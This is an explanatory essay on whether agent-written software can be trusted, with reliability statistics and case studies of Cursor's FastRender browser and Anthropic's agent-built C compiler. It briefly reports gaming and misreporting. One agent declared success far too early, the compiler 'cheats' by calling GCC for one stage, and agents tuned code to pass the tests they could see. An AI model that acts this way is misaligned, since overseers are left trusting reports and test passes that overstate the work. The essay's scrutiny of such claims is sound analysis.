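# Can AI-written software be trusted at scale? What demonstrations, tests and use show about the reliability of agent-generated code

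## What reliability means, and what a demonstration can show of it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can read, write, run and test code without a person approving each step. The software around the model, called the harness (or scaffold), supplies the tasks, tools and tests, and passes the results back to the model. With a good harness and enough computing time, agents now write whole programs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had agents write a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines, and the makers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used agents to port about a million lines of code from one programming language to another.

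Agents take days or weeks to produce work of this size, and a person would need far longer just to read it. Whoever accepts such code therefore has to judge it largely by a demonstration, a set of tests, or what happens once people use it. Software engineers have long asked how far to trust each of these, and most of the useful answers predate language models.

### Three claims behind one demonstration

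A demonstration is a program or run chosen as evidence of what a system can do and shown without a count of the attempts behind it. When a company announces that its agents have built a compiler, the demonstration supports only the claim that the agents produced that program, and even then it may be unclear how much of the work was theirs. Readers tend to infer also that the agents usually produce such programs when asked, and that the compiler works dependably for its users.

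A single demonstration is still useful, because one success refutes the claim that a thing cannot be done. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend long one-off trials on this ground in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. A benchmark (a large set of automatically graded tasks) measures average performance on a small budget, whereas an expensive single run can show what agents achieve under favourable conditions that may soon become ordinary. They acknowledge that if the chance of success is low, a single success shows that the task is feasible but reveals very little about a typical attempt.

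Readers can't work out an agent's success rate from a demonstration unless they know how many attempts the team made. Suppose an agent completes some task one time in ten. A team that tries twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the program it then shows looks the same as the work of an agent that never fails. The team also picks the task, and people may intervene along the way. In a trial by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store after two dry runs and about eight hours of human setup. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent failed to find login details it already had. We know this because Kapoor and colleagues reported it. They also reported that Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

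Showing that an agent usually succeeds requires repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times each on web-research tasks and simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and 24 months of model releases had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. An agent can look both capable and erratic because a 60% chance of success per attempt gives it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. None of the tasks was a programming project, so the figures do not carry over to coding agents, but tests of those agents should also check for a gap between best-case and typical performance.

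In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider how much confidence to place in a development method that has always succeeded so far. If each project is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and we start with no opinion about that chance, then after *n* successes and no failures our expected chance of success on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success gives two thirds, and nine give ten elevenths, or about 91%. A demonstration supports a figure lower than two thirds, because the formula requires every trial to be counted and failed ones may have gone unreported.

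All of this concerns the reliability of the agent, which is separate from the reliability of the programs it writes and is described in different terms. A consistent agent can write the same faulty program every time, and a sound program can sometimes come from an erratic agent.

### A date parser

A function of perhaps thirty lines can turn text such as 29/02/2000 into a date. Its specification is the statement of what it should do: read the day, month and four-digit year in that order, and return an error for dates that don't exist, such as 31/04/2026. If the specification didn't give the order, 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and neither answer would be wrong.

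Now suppose the programmer, human or agent, gets the leap-year rule slightly wrong. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The programmer leaves out all century years, so the function rejects 29/02/2000, a real date. Reliability is the probability that software runs without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions of use. The function is perfectly reliable in a diary for next year's appointments, where this fault never shows. On a form that asks people born between 1990 and 2015 for their date of birth, it fails for about one person in 9,500, because one of the 9,496 dates in that span is 29/02/2000.

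The same code can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, and at any moment it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Chance enters through the inputs it receives. A reliability figure therefore means little unless it comes with the conditions of use.

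A test also needs an oracle, a person or thing that decides whether each answer is right. The oracle may be a list of expected answers, or a trusted date library that does the same job as the program being tested. Differential testing gives both programs the same input and treats any difference in their answers as a sign of a fault. Fuzzing uses a machine to generate very large numbers of inputs to find failures. Oracles can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

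Hidden tests are tests that the agent cannot read or run while it writes the code. If the agent can see that the tests cover forty dates, it can store the forty answers and pass. More plausibly, it patches each failing date without getting the calendar rules right. Passing hidden tests is some evidence that the function works on dates the agent was not shown, though it does not prove the function correct.

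The last term is regression, which is a fault that a change causes in something that worked before. For example, someone asks for a date parser to accept month names as well as numbers, the agent rewrites it, and it can no longer read 31/12/2026.

### What a run without failures proves

Let *p* be the chance that the function fails on any one input. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, we rule out any *p* that would produce *n* passes less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

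Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 clean ones. A tester who tried 3,000 randomly drawn birth dates on the faulty date parser would miss the fault 73% of the time. With 30,000 dates, the tester would miss it about 4% of the time.

The bound rests on assumptions, and agent-written code puts pressure on most of them.

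The inputs must come from real conditions of use, in the proportions in which they will occur. Hand-written test suites rarely meet this requirement because good testers concentrate on awkward cases, which makes the suites better at finding faults but useless for the 3/*n* calculation. Correct results on some inputs also don't guarantee correct results on nearby ones. The parser handles 28/02/2000 and 01/03/2000 correctly but gets 29/02/2000 wrong.

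The runs must be independent. A suite of 1,000 tests that the agent runs thirty times is still 1,000 tests.

The oracle must catch every failure. If the "trusted" library has the same leap-year fault as the code under test, a million comparisons will agree and the fault will go undetected. Returning to their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that computing had in many cases become cheap enough for a team to simulate enormous amounts of testing, and that doubts about the test harness and the oracle then start to matter more than the number of runs.

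The bound also assumes that the tests did not shape the program. An agent that can run the tests will typically edit the program until it passes them, even if it still fails often on other inputs, so a clean test record no longer supports the bound. For agent-written code, this assumption probably fails more often than any other.

Finally, the program has to stay unchanged while clean runs are counted. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini warn against adding clean runs made after a fix to those made before it, because the fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. Strictly, the count restarts at zero after each fix, which is awkward for software that agents change many times a day.

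### Where testing runs out

Testing a date parser this way is quick, since a computer can check 30,000 dates almost at once. Testing is much harder when a failure could kill people, because the acceptable failure rate is so low. Civil aviation's standard is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how much testing it would take to show something close to that. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years, and one observed failure would still be very weak evidence of the failure rate.

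Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure should put the probability of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). By this formula, the odds are even that the program will run for another *t*₀ hours without failure. Anyone who wants even odds on a billion hours must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or have strong prior reasons for confidence.

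Finding and fixing faults is also a slow way to reach high reliability, because large faults show up early and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In another data set, on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

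Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. It would be surprising if programs from several runs of one language model failed more independently than those from separate human teams, since the runs share their training as well as the problem.

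Littlewood and Strigini consider what can add confidence in a program: experience with similar products, simple designs, small changes to a trusted design, critical functions kept in separate and simple parts, and mathematical proof. All of these help, but they have limits. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A proof may contain errors, and even a sound one covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification, the machine-checked kind of proof, is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A US National Academies report on dependable software notes that even an organisation with the very best development process can produce seriously flawed programs.

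These papers do not rule out measuring software reliability. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million, though they regard that figure as optimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is practical in every case. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers kept crediting them with a fixed numerical ceiling that they had never set. Their point was that each claim requires a certain amount of evidence, which anyone can work out before making the claim. Most software that agents write today doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. Gathering enough evidence for that software is feasible,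 and the question is whether anyone has done it.

### Volume, and the human baseline

Agents change the amount of code more obviously than they change its quality. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer leaves one fault in every thousand lines and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. A compiler of 100,000 lines then contains 100 faults and takes 500 hours to read. A port of a million lines contains 1,000 faults and takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and agents would probably have rewritten the code before the reviewer finished. The fault rate is the same in both cases, but a person can no longer read everything, so many teams lose a check they have relied on without measuring what it caught.

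An agent can produce more faults in total than a person even if it makes fewer per line. If it makes half as many faults per line but writes ten times as many lines, it produces five times as many faults. Whether the extra code is worth the extra faults depends on what that code does and how often anyone runs it.

Agent-written code also has to be compared with real human code, which has faults too. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the 27 human-written versions failed on average on 0.0007 of inputs, or about one in 1,400. That is seven times the one-in-10,000 rate used as a target above. Programs from a 1980s experiment are a poor yardstick for a modern codebase, but they show that having faults is not an objection to agent-written code in particular. The objection has to be that agent-written code has more faults, worse ones, or ones that are harder to find and repair.

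The right human code to compare with depends on the case. A new program should be compared with what a competent team would have written for the same purpose, ideally with the same time or money. A replacement has to meet a higher standard, because the old program has years of use behind it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some complex software has achieved very high reliability, such as the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. We know about such successes because many copies ran for a long time, and a rewrite starts without that record even if its code is better.

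### What to ask of each case

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed published one-off trials and found that almost every one lacked something basic: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or the cost reported alongside the result. Their recommendations and the statistics above suggest what to ask when someone presents a large piece of agent-written software.

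The evidence a demonstration needs depends on what its makers claim. "It compiles the Linux kernel" and "it can replace your compiler" need very different evidence. It also matters who chose the tests and whether they resemble real use. A suite that the original program's developers built over many years is harder to satisfy by accident than one the agent wrote for itself. If the agent could see the tests while it worked, a perfect score shows that it can satisfy those tests, but the 3/*n* bound does not apply.

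Readers also need to know how many attempts the team made, how it chose the one it showed, who designed the harness, and when people stepped in. They need the results of independent checks and later use as well, since accounts of these trials often come only from the people who ran them. For Anthropic's compiler and the web browser that agents wrote at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, some of the outside evidence is in the projects' public issue trackers, where people who tried to build and run the code reported problems.

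## Cursor's web browser, written by hundreds of agents

A web browser turns a page's code into something a person can read and click. It parses the HTML, which holds the page's text and structure, applies style rules written in CSS, works out where every box and line of text belongs, and draws the result. It also runs the JavaScript that most pages include. Public standards describe all of this in great detail, and large teams have spent decades working on the browsers in common use.

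On 14 January 2026 Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which described agents that had spent about a week working on a new web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, wrote that the agents had produced over a million lines of code. He presented the project as research on coordinating agents and concluded that hundreds of them could make "real progress on ambitious projects". He linked to the code and showed a video of rendered pages, but he gave no build instructions or test results and never wrote that the browser worked.

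Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a stronger claim on X, writing "We built a browser", though he added that it "kind of works". His post had over six million views by 23 January, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* omits that qualification and ends with "delivers a working browser".

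### How the agents worked

Lin first gave all the agents equal status and a shared file in which each one claimed its task. Agents locked the file and failed to release it, so twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin then split the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers did them, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to go on. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (FastRender is the browser's name), gives the total as nearly 30,000 commits, or saved sets of changes.

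The agents could check their work against copies of the web standards included in the project and compare screenshots of their pages with a reference image. They wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code. The agents could see all of these checks as they worked, so none was a hidden test.

Lin also traded correctness for speed. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he explains that the system stalled when he required every commit to be free of errors, because many agents tried to fix the same small fault. He therefore let them commit code that did not compile and relied on other agents to fix it soon afterwards. He reports that the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figures. He also removed an "integrator" agent that controlled quality, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He suggests that such a system may need a separate clean copy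 of the code, which an agent repairs before each release.

People could stop a run once it had started, but they could not steer it. That supports the claim of a week without human help, but the week came late in a longer project. Lin had begun around November 2025 with a single agent, which lost track of its work and declared success far too early. His team then tried several harness designs and rewrote the instructions as they saw what went wrong. Lin doesn't say how many runs there were, so readers can't work out a success rate.

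### What outsiders found in the repository

Two days after Lin's first post, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and could not. Their post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), reported 34 compiler errors and said they could not find a clean build among the latest 100 commits. Recent pull requests had been merged despite failing automated checks.

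The broken build is well established, and Lin's policy of tolerating errors largely explains it. The failing checks are weaker evidence about the code. embedding-shapes noted that some failures came from mistakes in the files that configure the checks. Another visitor, who counted 247 successes in 160,469 runs, attributed the failures to an exceeded spending limit.

embedding-shapes also suspected that the browser had never built at all. The 100 commits cannot show that. They are about 0.3% of the total, and at the peak rate that Lin reports, roughly 1,000 commits an hour, agents would have produced them in six minutes. Another programmer reportedly got the code to compile after two hours of fixing errors and bugs, and found that "some pages take a literal minute to load". Writing on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the name embedding-shape, the critic objected that a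 person had then done the last mile, whereas Cursor had claimed autonomous coding. That is a fair objection to the claim of autonomy. It also means that the code was a couple of hours' work away from running, which is much closer than the 34 errors suggest.

By 19 January the project had working build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note that shares its title with Lin's post, followed them on a Mac and got a browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which Willison found usable but a little slow. JavaScript did not run because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that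 part. Lin writes that agents neglected speed until he gave them explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

It is less clear who repaired the build. The critic noticed that author names and addresses changed in the commit history around that time and suspected that people had patched the code by hand. In a follow-up, Lin calls the agents' work "almost entirely runnable without human intervention" but does not say what intervention it did need.

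### How much the agents borrowed

Truell had said that the rendering engine was written from scratch, including its HTML parsing, and that it had a custom JavaScript engine. People who read the project's dependency list found html5ever and cssparser, the HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started. They also found QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Some critics then dismissed the whole browser as a wrapper around Servo.

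The list does contradict "from scratch", but calling the browser a wrapper goes too far. Servo's parsers only read the page, and other code has to lay it out and draw it. Willison took the obvious rendering glitches as a sign that no existing engine was doing that job. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents hadn't just wired up dependencies or copied an existing engine. He thought the result was worse, a uniquely bad design that could never support a real web engine.

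Lin told Willison that the agents had picked almost all the libraries themselves, because he had never specified how much they should write from scratch. Skia, which draws graphics, and HarfBuzz, which arranges letters into lines of text, were ordinary choices. Taffy is harder to reconcile with the project's aim, because layout is a central job of a browser engine and Taffy computes two of the main kinds. The agents copied Taffy into the project and kept modifying it. Lin believes that one agent added QuickJS as a stopgap because it needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs. He reports that listing forbidden libraries in a later run corrected the problem.

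Lin also concedes that an early version without JavaScript ended up with an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. He blames the specification he gave the agents.

### Broken software or a sign of capability

Jason Gorman, managing director of the UK software consultancy Codemanship, saw the project as proof that scaling up agents produces broken software, according to The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, largely agreed, but told The Register it was impressive that the browser worked at all and that agents could manage a codebase of that size, even poorly.

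Gorman is right about the code that Cursor published in mid-January, but his general conclusion about agents rests on a single project, as Truell's does. Lin had also chosen to tolerate errors, so the state of the code at any commit partly reflects that choice. A fairer test would have been to require a clean build at the end of each run and count how often the agents delivered one.

Early in January, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI assistance by 2029. After running FastRender, he wrote that he might have been off by three years, though he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. The evidence supports his revised timing reasonably well, since agents did write software that lays out and draws real pages, though with borrowed parts and perhaps some human repair.

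The same evidence is nearly useless for estimating how often FastRender displays a page correctly, because Willison published screenshots of only two sites, Lin demonstrated only three, and each chose which sites to show. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor who works on long-running agents, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

### A browser in 20,000 lines

embedding-shape, who had criticized Cursor's project, then built a browser with one agent, OpenAI's Codex, and described the work in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. Codex ran on GPT-5.2, the model behind Cursor's project. The rules allowed three days and no third-party Rust libraries, and the browser had to run on Windows, macOS and X11, the window system common on Linux. The browser came to about 20,000 lines of code. According to embedding-shape, about 14,000 were for the engine and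 X11 support, and the rest were for Windows and macOS support. The browser relies on the operating system to draw text and images.

Willison (2026), in a note also called *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that he opened his blog in that browser and found everything in the right place except one missing image. He had thought a browser would need many agents and millions of lines of code, but he changed his mind. When the Hacker News user Imustaskforhelp asked him where massively parallel agents still made sense, he replied that he was waiting for concrete evidence that they were worthwhile.

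Reports differ on the length of Cursor's browser. Lin says agents wrote over a million lines across 1,000 files in close to a week. Willison gives 1.6 million lines of Rust. Truell claimed more than three million lines across thousands of files but did not break the number down. The repository also held a modified copy of Taffy, the unfinished JavaScript engine and the text of the web standards, so its total line count would be well above that of the browser's own code. That may explain the gap, though nobody at Cursor has said so in the accounts above.

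Line counts for other projects also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a repository of about a million lines that three engineers built with agents in five months, but that total includes documentation and internal tools as well as the product. Some of the lines may also be unnecessary. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, one programmer reports from experience, mostly with Python, that agents commonly produce two to three times more code than a task needs.

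By Willison's figures, Cursor's browser, FastRender, had 80 times as much code as its small rival but did not display his blog any better. The comparison is rough because FastRender attempted more, including its own JavaScript engine, and because a skilled engineer directed the smaller project while Cursor's agents ran unattended. Two people's screenshots of a few pages are also too little evidence to rank the browsers. But if one agent can get a similar result with 20,000 lines, a million lines is not evidence of how much a program can do.

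Length is better treated as a drawback. At the illustrative rates used earlier (one fault per thousand lines, 200 lines read an hour), the small browser would have 20 faults and take 100 hours to read. Cursor's browser, at 1.6 million lines, would have 1,600 faults and take 8,000 hours to read, or about four working years.

### The tests neither browser reported

A much better measure is web-platform-tests, a public collection of tests shared by the teams behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Each test checks some behaviour that a web standard requires. Many run a short JavaScript program that reads a value from the browser, such as the width of a box, and compares it with the right answer. Others load two pages that use different code but should look identical, and compare the images. A separate suite, Test262, covers the JavaScript language itself. The results show which parts of the standards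 a browser implements correctly.

A score on these tests would have been better evidence than screenshots, because neither Lin nor his critic would have chosen the pages. It still would not have given a failure rate in everyday use, since the tests concentrate on unusual cases, and it would have revealed little about speed. The tests are also public, so agents can work towards passing them. Willison had called such suites the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI, because existing tests make the job much easier. FastRender had JavaScript switched off, so it could not have run the tests that depend on it.

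Neither of Lin's posts gives a conformance score for FastRender, and Willison mentions none for the one-agent browser. Without scores, we can't reliably tell which browser handles more of the web correctly or how far either falls short of Chrome. The C compiler that sixteen agents wrote at Anthropic was tested more strictly.

### Do generated projects run at all?

FastRender's first problem was that a stranger who downloaded the code could not run it. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, measured how common this is in more ordinary projects, such as web scrapers, data analysis scripts and web servers. They wrote 100 prompts and gave each one to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every prompt, they asked for complete code, a full list of the libraries it needed, and brief instructions, and stressed that the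 project must work in a clean environment.

The team then tried to run each of the 300 projects on a freshly reset Linux machine, using only the libraries that the agent had listed. A project that needed any repair counted as a failure. In all, 205 projects (68.3%) ran.

| Agent | Python (40 projects) | JavaScript (35) | Java (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 | 21 | 20 | 73 |
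| Gemini | 40 | 25 | 7 | 72 |
| Codex | 35 | 19 | 6 | 60 |
| All three | 107 of 120 (89.2%) | 65 of 105 (61.9%) | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |

Java did worst overall, but results varied widely between agents. Claude Code got 20 of its 25 Java projects to run, while the other two agents got 7 and 6. With 25 Java projects per agent, the percentages are imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

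Vangala and colleagues set out to study missing libraries, but these caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Fifty projects had bugs in the code itself, such as wrong file locations or variables used before they had a value. Another 16 were too malformed for the team to process. Four clashed with the operating system, and the remaining 15 had other problems, such as libraries that needed incompatible versions of each other. Under the strict rule, failures also included 14 projects that started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. Counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 73%.

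Vangala and colleagues overstate the importance of another finding. A typical Python project listed three libraries but loaded 37 when it ran. Libraries normally depend on other libraries, which the installer fetches automatically, so a short list isn't a fault in itself.

The study is valuable because it counts every project, including the failures that a company would leave out of a demonstration. But its success rates are dated, since all three agents are from 2025. The researchers recommend that agents test their projects in a clean environment and revise them, which suggests that these agents mostly wrote their code in one pass. An agent in a good harness would catch many of the same errors by running the program. The study also had no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether programmers given the same prompts would have done better.

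The standard for success was also very low, because the researchers checked whether a project ran but not whether it gave the right answers. A date parser that rejected the valid date 29 February 2000 would have counted as a success.

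## Anthropic's C compiler, written by sixteen agents

A compiler turns source code that people write, here in the language C, into instructions that a processor can run. Errors in a compiler do more damage than errors in most software because they can affect every program it translates. The compiler splits the source code into words and symbols, works out their structure, and builds a simpler intermediate version that it can rearrange to make the program faster. It then turns this version into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler converts that into machine code, and a linker joins the code from many files into one program.

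A compiler can reject a valid program, crash, or produce a program that doesn't do what the source code says. The last fault, called a miscompilation, is the worst of the three because nothing warns the user. Programmers notice a crash at once, as *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) points out, but a miscompilation can stay hidden until the compiled program fails in production. Even then, they will probably look for the mistake in their own source code rather than in the compiler.

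*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a bug in a heavily patched version of GCC, the long-established free compiler, that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux. It miscompiled a five-line function comparing 1 with 255, so the function reported that 1 was greater. The compiler had mishandled the difference between the two numbers' types, only one of which allowed negative values.

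### Sixteen agents in a loop

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which its researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler, so most of the output must have been reasoning, commands and code that isn't in the final version.

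Each agent had its own isolated environment, and a loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system blocked the second. No agent planned or supervised the others' work. A similar arrangement had worked badly for Cursor's browser. Carlini's agents may have done better because they had a long list of failing tests, each of which was a separate, well-defined task.

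People supplied that list. Carlini writes that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them. He kept test output short so it wouldn't crowd out other information in the model's working memory, and added a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests. Near the end, agents often broke working features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to stop such changes. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who likewise said that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around problems that stopped all 16 agents.

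Carlini calls the project a capability benchmark. He wanted to find what models can "just barely achieve" today, as a guide to what later models will do reliably. He had given earlier Claude 4 models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He doesn't say how many full runs he made with Opus 4.6, so its success rate is unknown.

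### How GCC located the faults

At first the agents divided the work easily because each one could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to divide because it is one enormous program. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

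Carlini solved this problem by using GCC as an oracle. His new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the combined kernel worked, the problem was not in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow the search. Agents with different selections of files found different faults, so they could work in parallel again.

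This kind of search is fast. An outside tester's kernel configuration had 2,844 C files. If the new compiler got exactly one of them wrong, halving the suspects with each build would find it in at most 12 builds. Carlini had to search separately for pairs of files that failed together even though each worked on its own.

GCC helped the agents locate bugs, but booting the kernel was a coarse test. A kernel can boot even if the compiler has mistranslated code the test never runs, such as the driver for a device that the machine doesn't have. The agents also kept working until the kernel passed this test, so its success doesn't show how often the compiler fails on other programs. The method needs a trusted program that already does the same job, which most new software doesn't have.

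### The claims and their limits

Carlini reports that the compiler builds a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It can compile a working copy of the 1993 video game Doom.

Carlini also describes what the compiler can't do. An x86 processor starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for this stage. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here". The compiler doesn't need this help on ARM or RISC-V. The agents had started on an assembler and a linker, but both still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler can't compile some projects, and the programs it produces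 with every optimization on are slower than those GCC produces with every optimization off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed. New features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### What the first outside testers found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on the "hello world" example in its own instructions. On a fresh Fedora or Ubuntu system, it didn't look in the right folders for two standard files. The report drew over 200 comments. The fault was in the setup, so it is little evidence of how well the compiler translates C, but it shows that nobody had tried the instructions on a clean copy of those systems.

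*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post that calls the program CCC for "Claude's C Compiler", describes a more demanding test. The compiler accepted all 2,844 C files of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the build failed when the linker reported 40,784 undefined references. The blogger fairly concludes that the claim to compile the kernel needs qualifying. The result doesn't refute Carlini, though, because he had used GCC's assembler and linker for his video. The blogger used GCC for the 16-bit stage and for files already in assembly language, but doesn't mention using it to assemble the new compiler's own output. That difference from Carlini's setup may explain the failure.

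The same blogger compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations. The answers matched, but the new compiler's version took 2 hours and 6 minutes, against 10.3 seconds for GCC without optimization. One query accounts for about 98% of that time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047, or roughly 158,000 times as long. Without that query, the new compiler's version would take 10 to 15 times as long as GCC's.

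The blogger blames inefficient code, which made each step about four times slower, and poor use of the processor's cache, which made it another two or three times slower, and writes that these slowdowns compounded over a billion steps. But if each step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take only 12 times as long. GCC's version can't have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds either, since that would be more than 20 billion a second. The two versions probably did different amounts of work to reach the same answer. A miscompilation in the part of SQLite that decides how to run a query would explain this, and would mean the compiler got SQLite wrong even though every answer was right, but the blogger doesn't investigate the possibility.

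Small hand-written programs turned up fewer problems. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, another blogger tested pointer arithmetic, recursion, function pointers and awkward floating-point values, and the results matched GCC's. The tests cover important features, but a dozen or so short programs can't reliably reveal a fault that affects one program in a hundred.

In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a veteran compiler writer describes testing the compiler on examples from his book on the C standard. It handled obscure features that he expected to cause trouble, but it accepted many programs that the standard requires a compiler to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. He suggests that this is because the model learned from public code, nearly all of which compiles and so contains no such errors. The choice of tests could explain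 it equally well, because a suite that only checks whether valid programs run correctly can't reveal that a compiler accepts invalid ones.

He also found code for a standard optimization that removes repeated calculations, but the compiler's output for the few tests he checked still contained them. Someone who read only the source code would have thought the optimization worked.

### Random programs as tests

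John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah produced Csmith and YARPGen, two of the best-known tools for finding miscompilations. Both generate random C programs. A Csmith program performs a series of calculations and then prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables. In differential testing, the tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums. YARPGen tracks the values as it generates a program, so it can also predict the program's output.

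The hard part is generating random programs that have only one right answer. The C standard gives no meaning to some operations, such as signed arithmetic whose result is too large for its type. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson give an example in *CSMITHEDGE*, a function that prints a message if the square of a 32-bit number is negative. Given 1,000,000, whose square doesn't fit into 32 bits, the function prints the message when GCC 7.5 compiles it without optimization, but not when GCC optimizes it. The standard allows both results. A generator that produced such programs would raise many false alarms, so Csmith and YARPGen are both carefully designed to avoid them.

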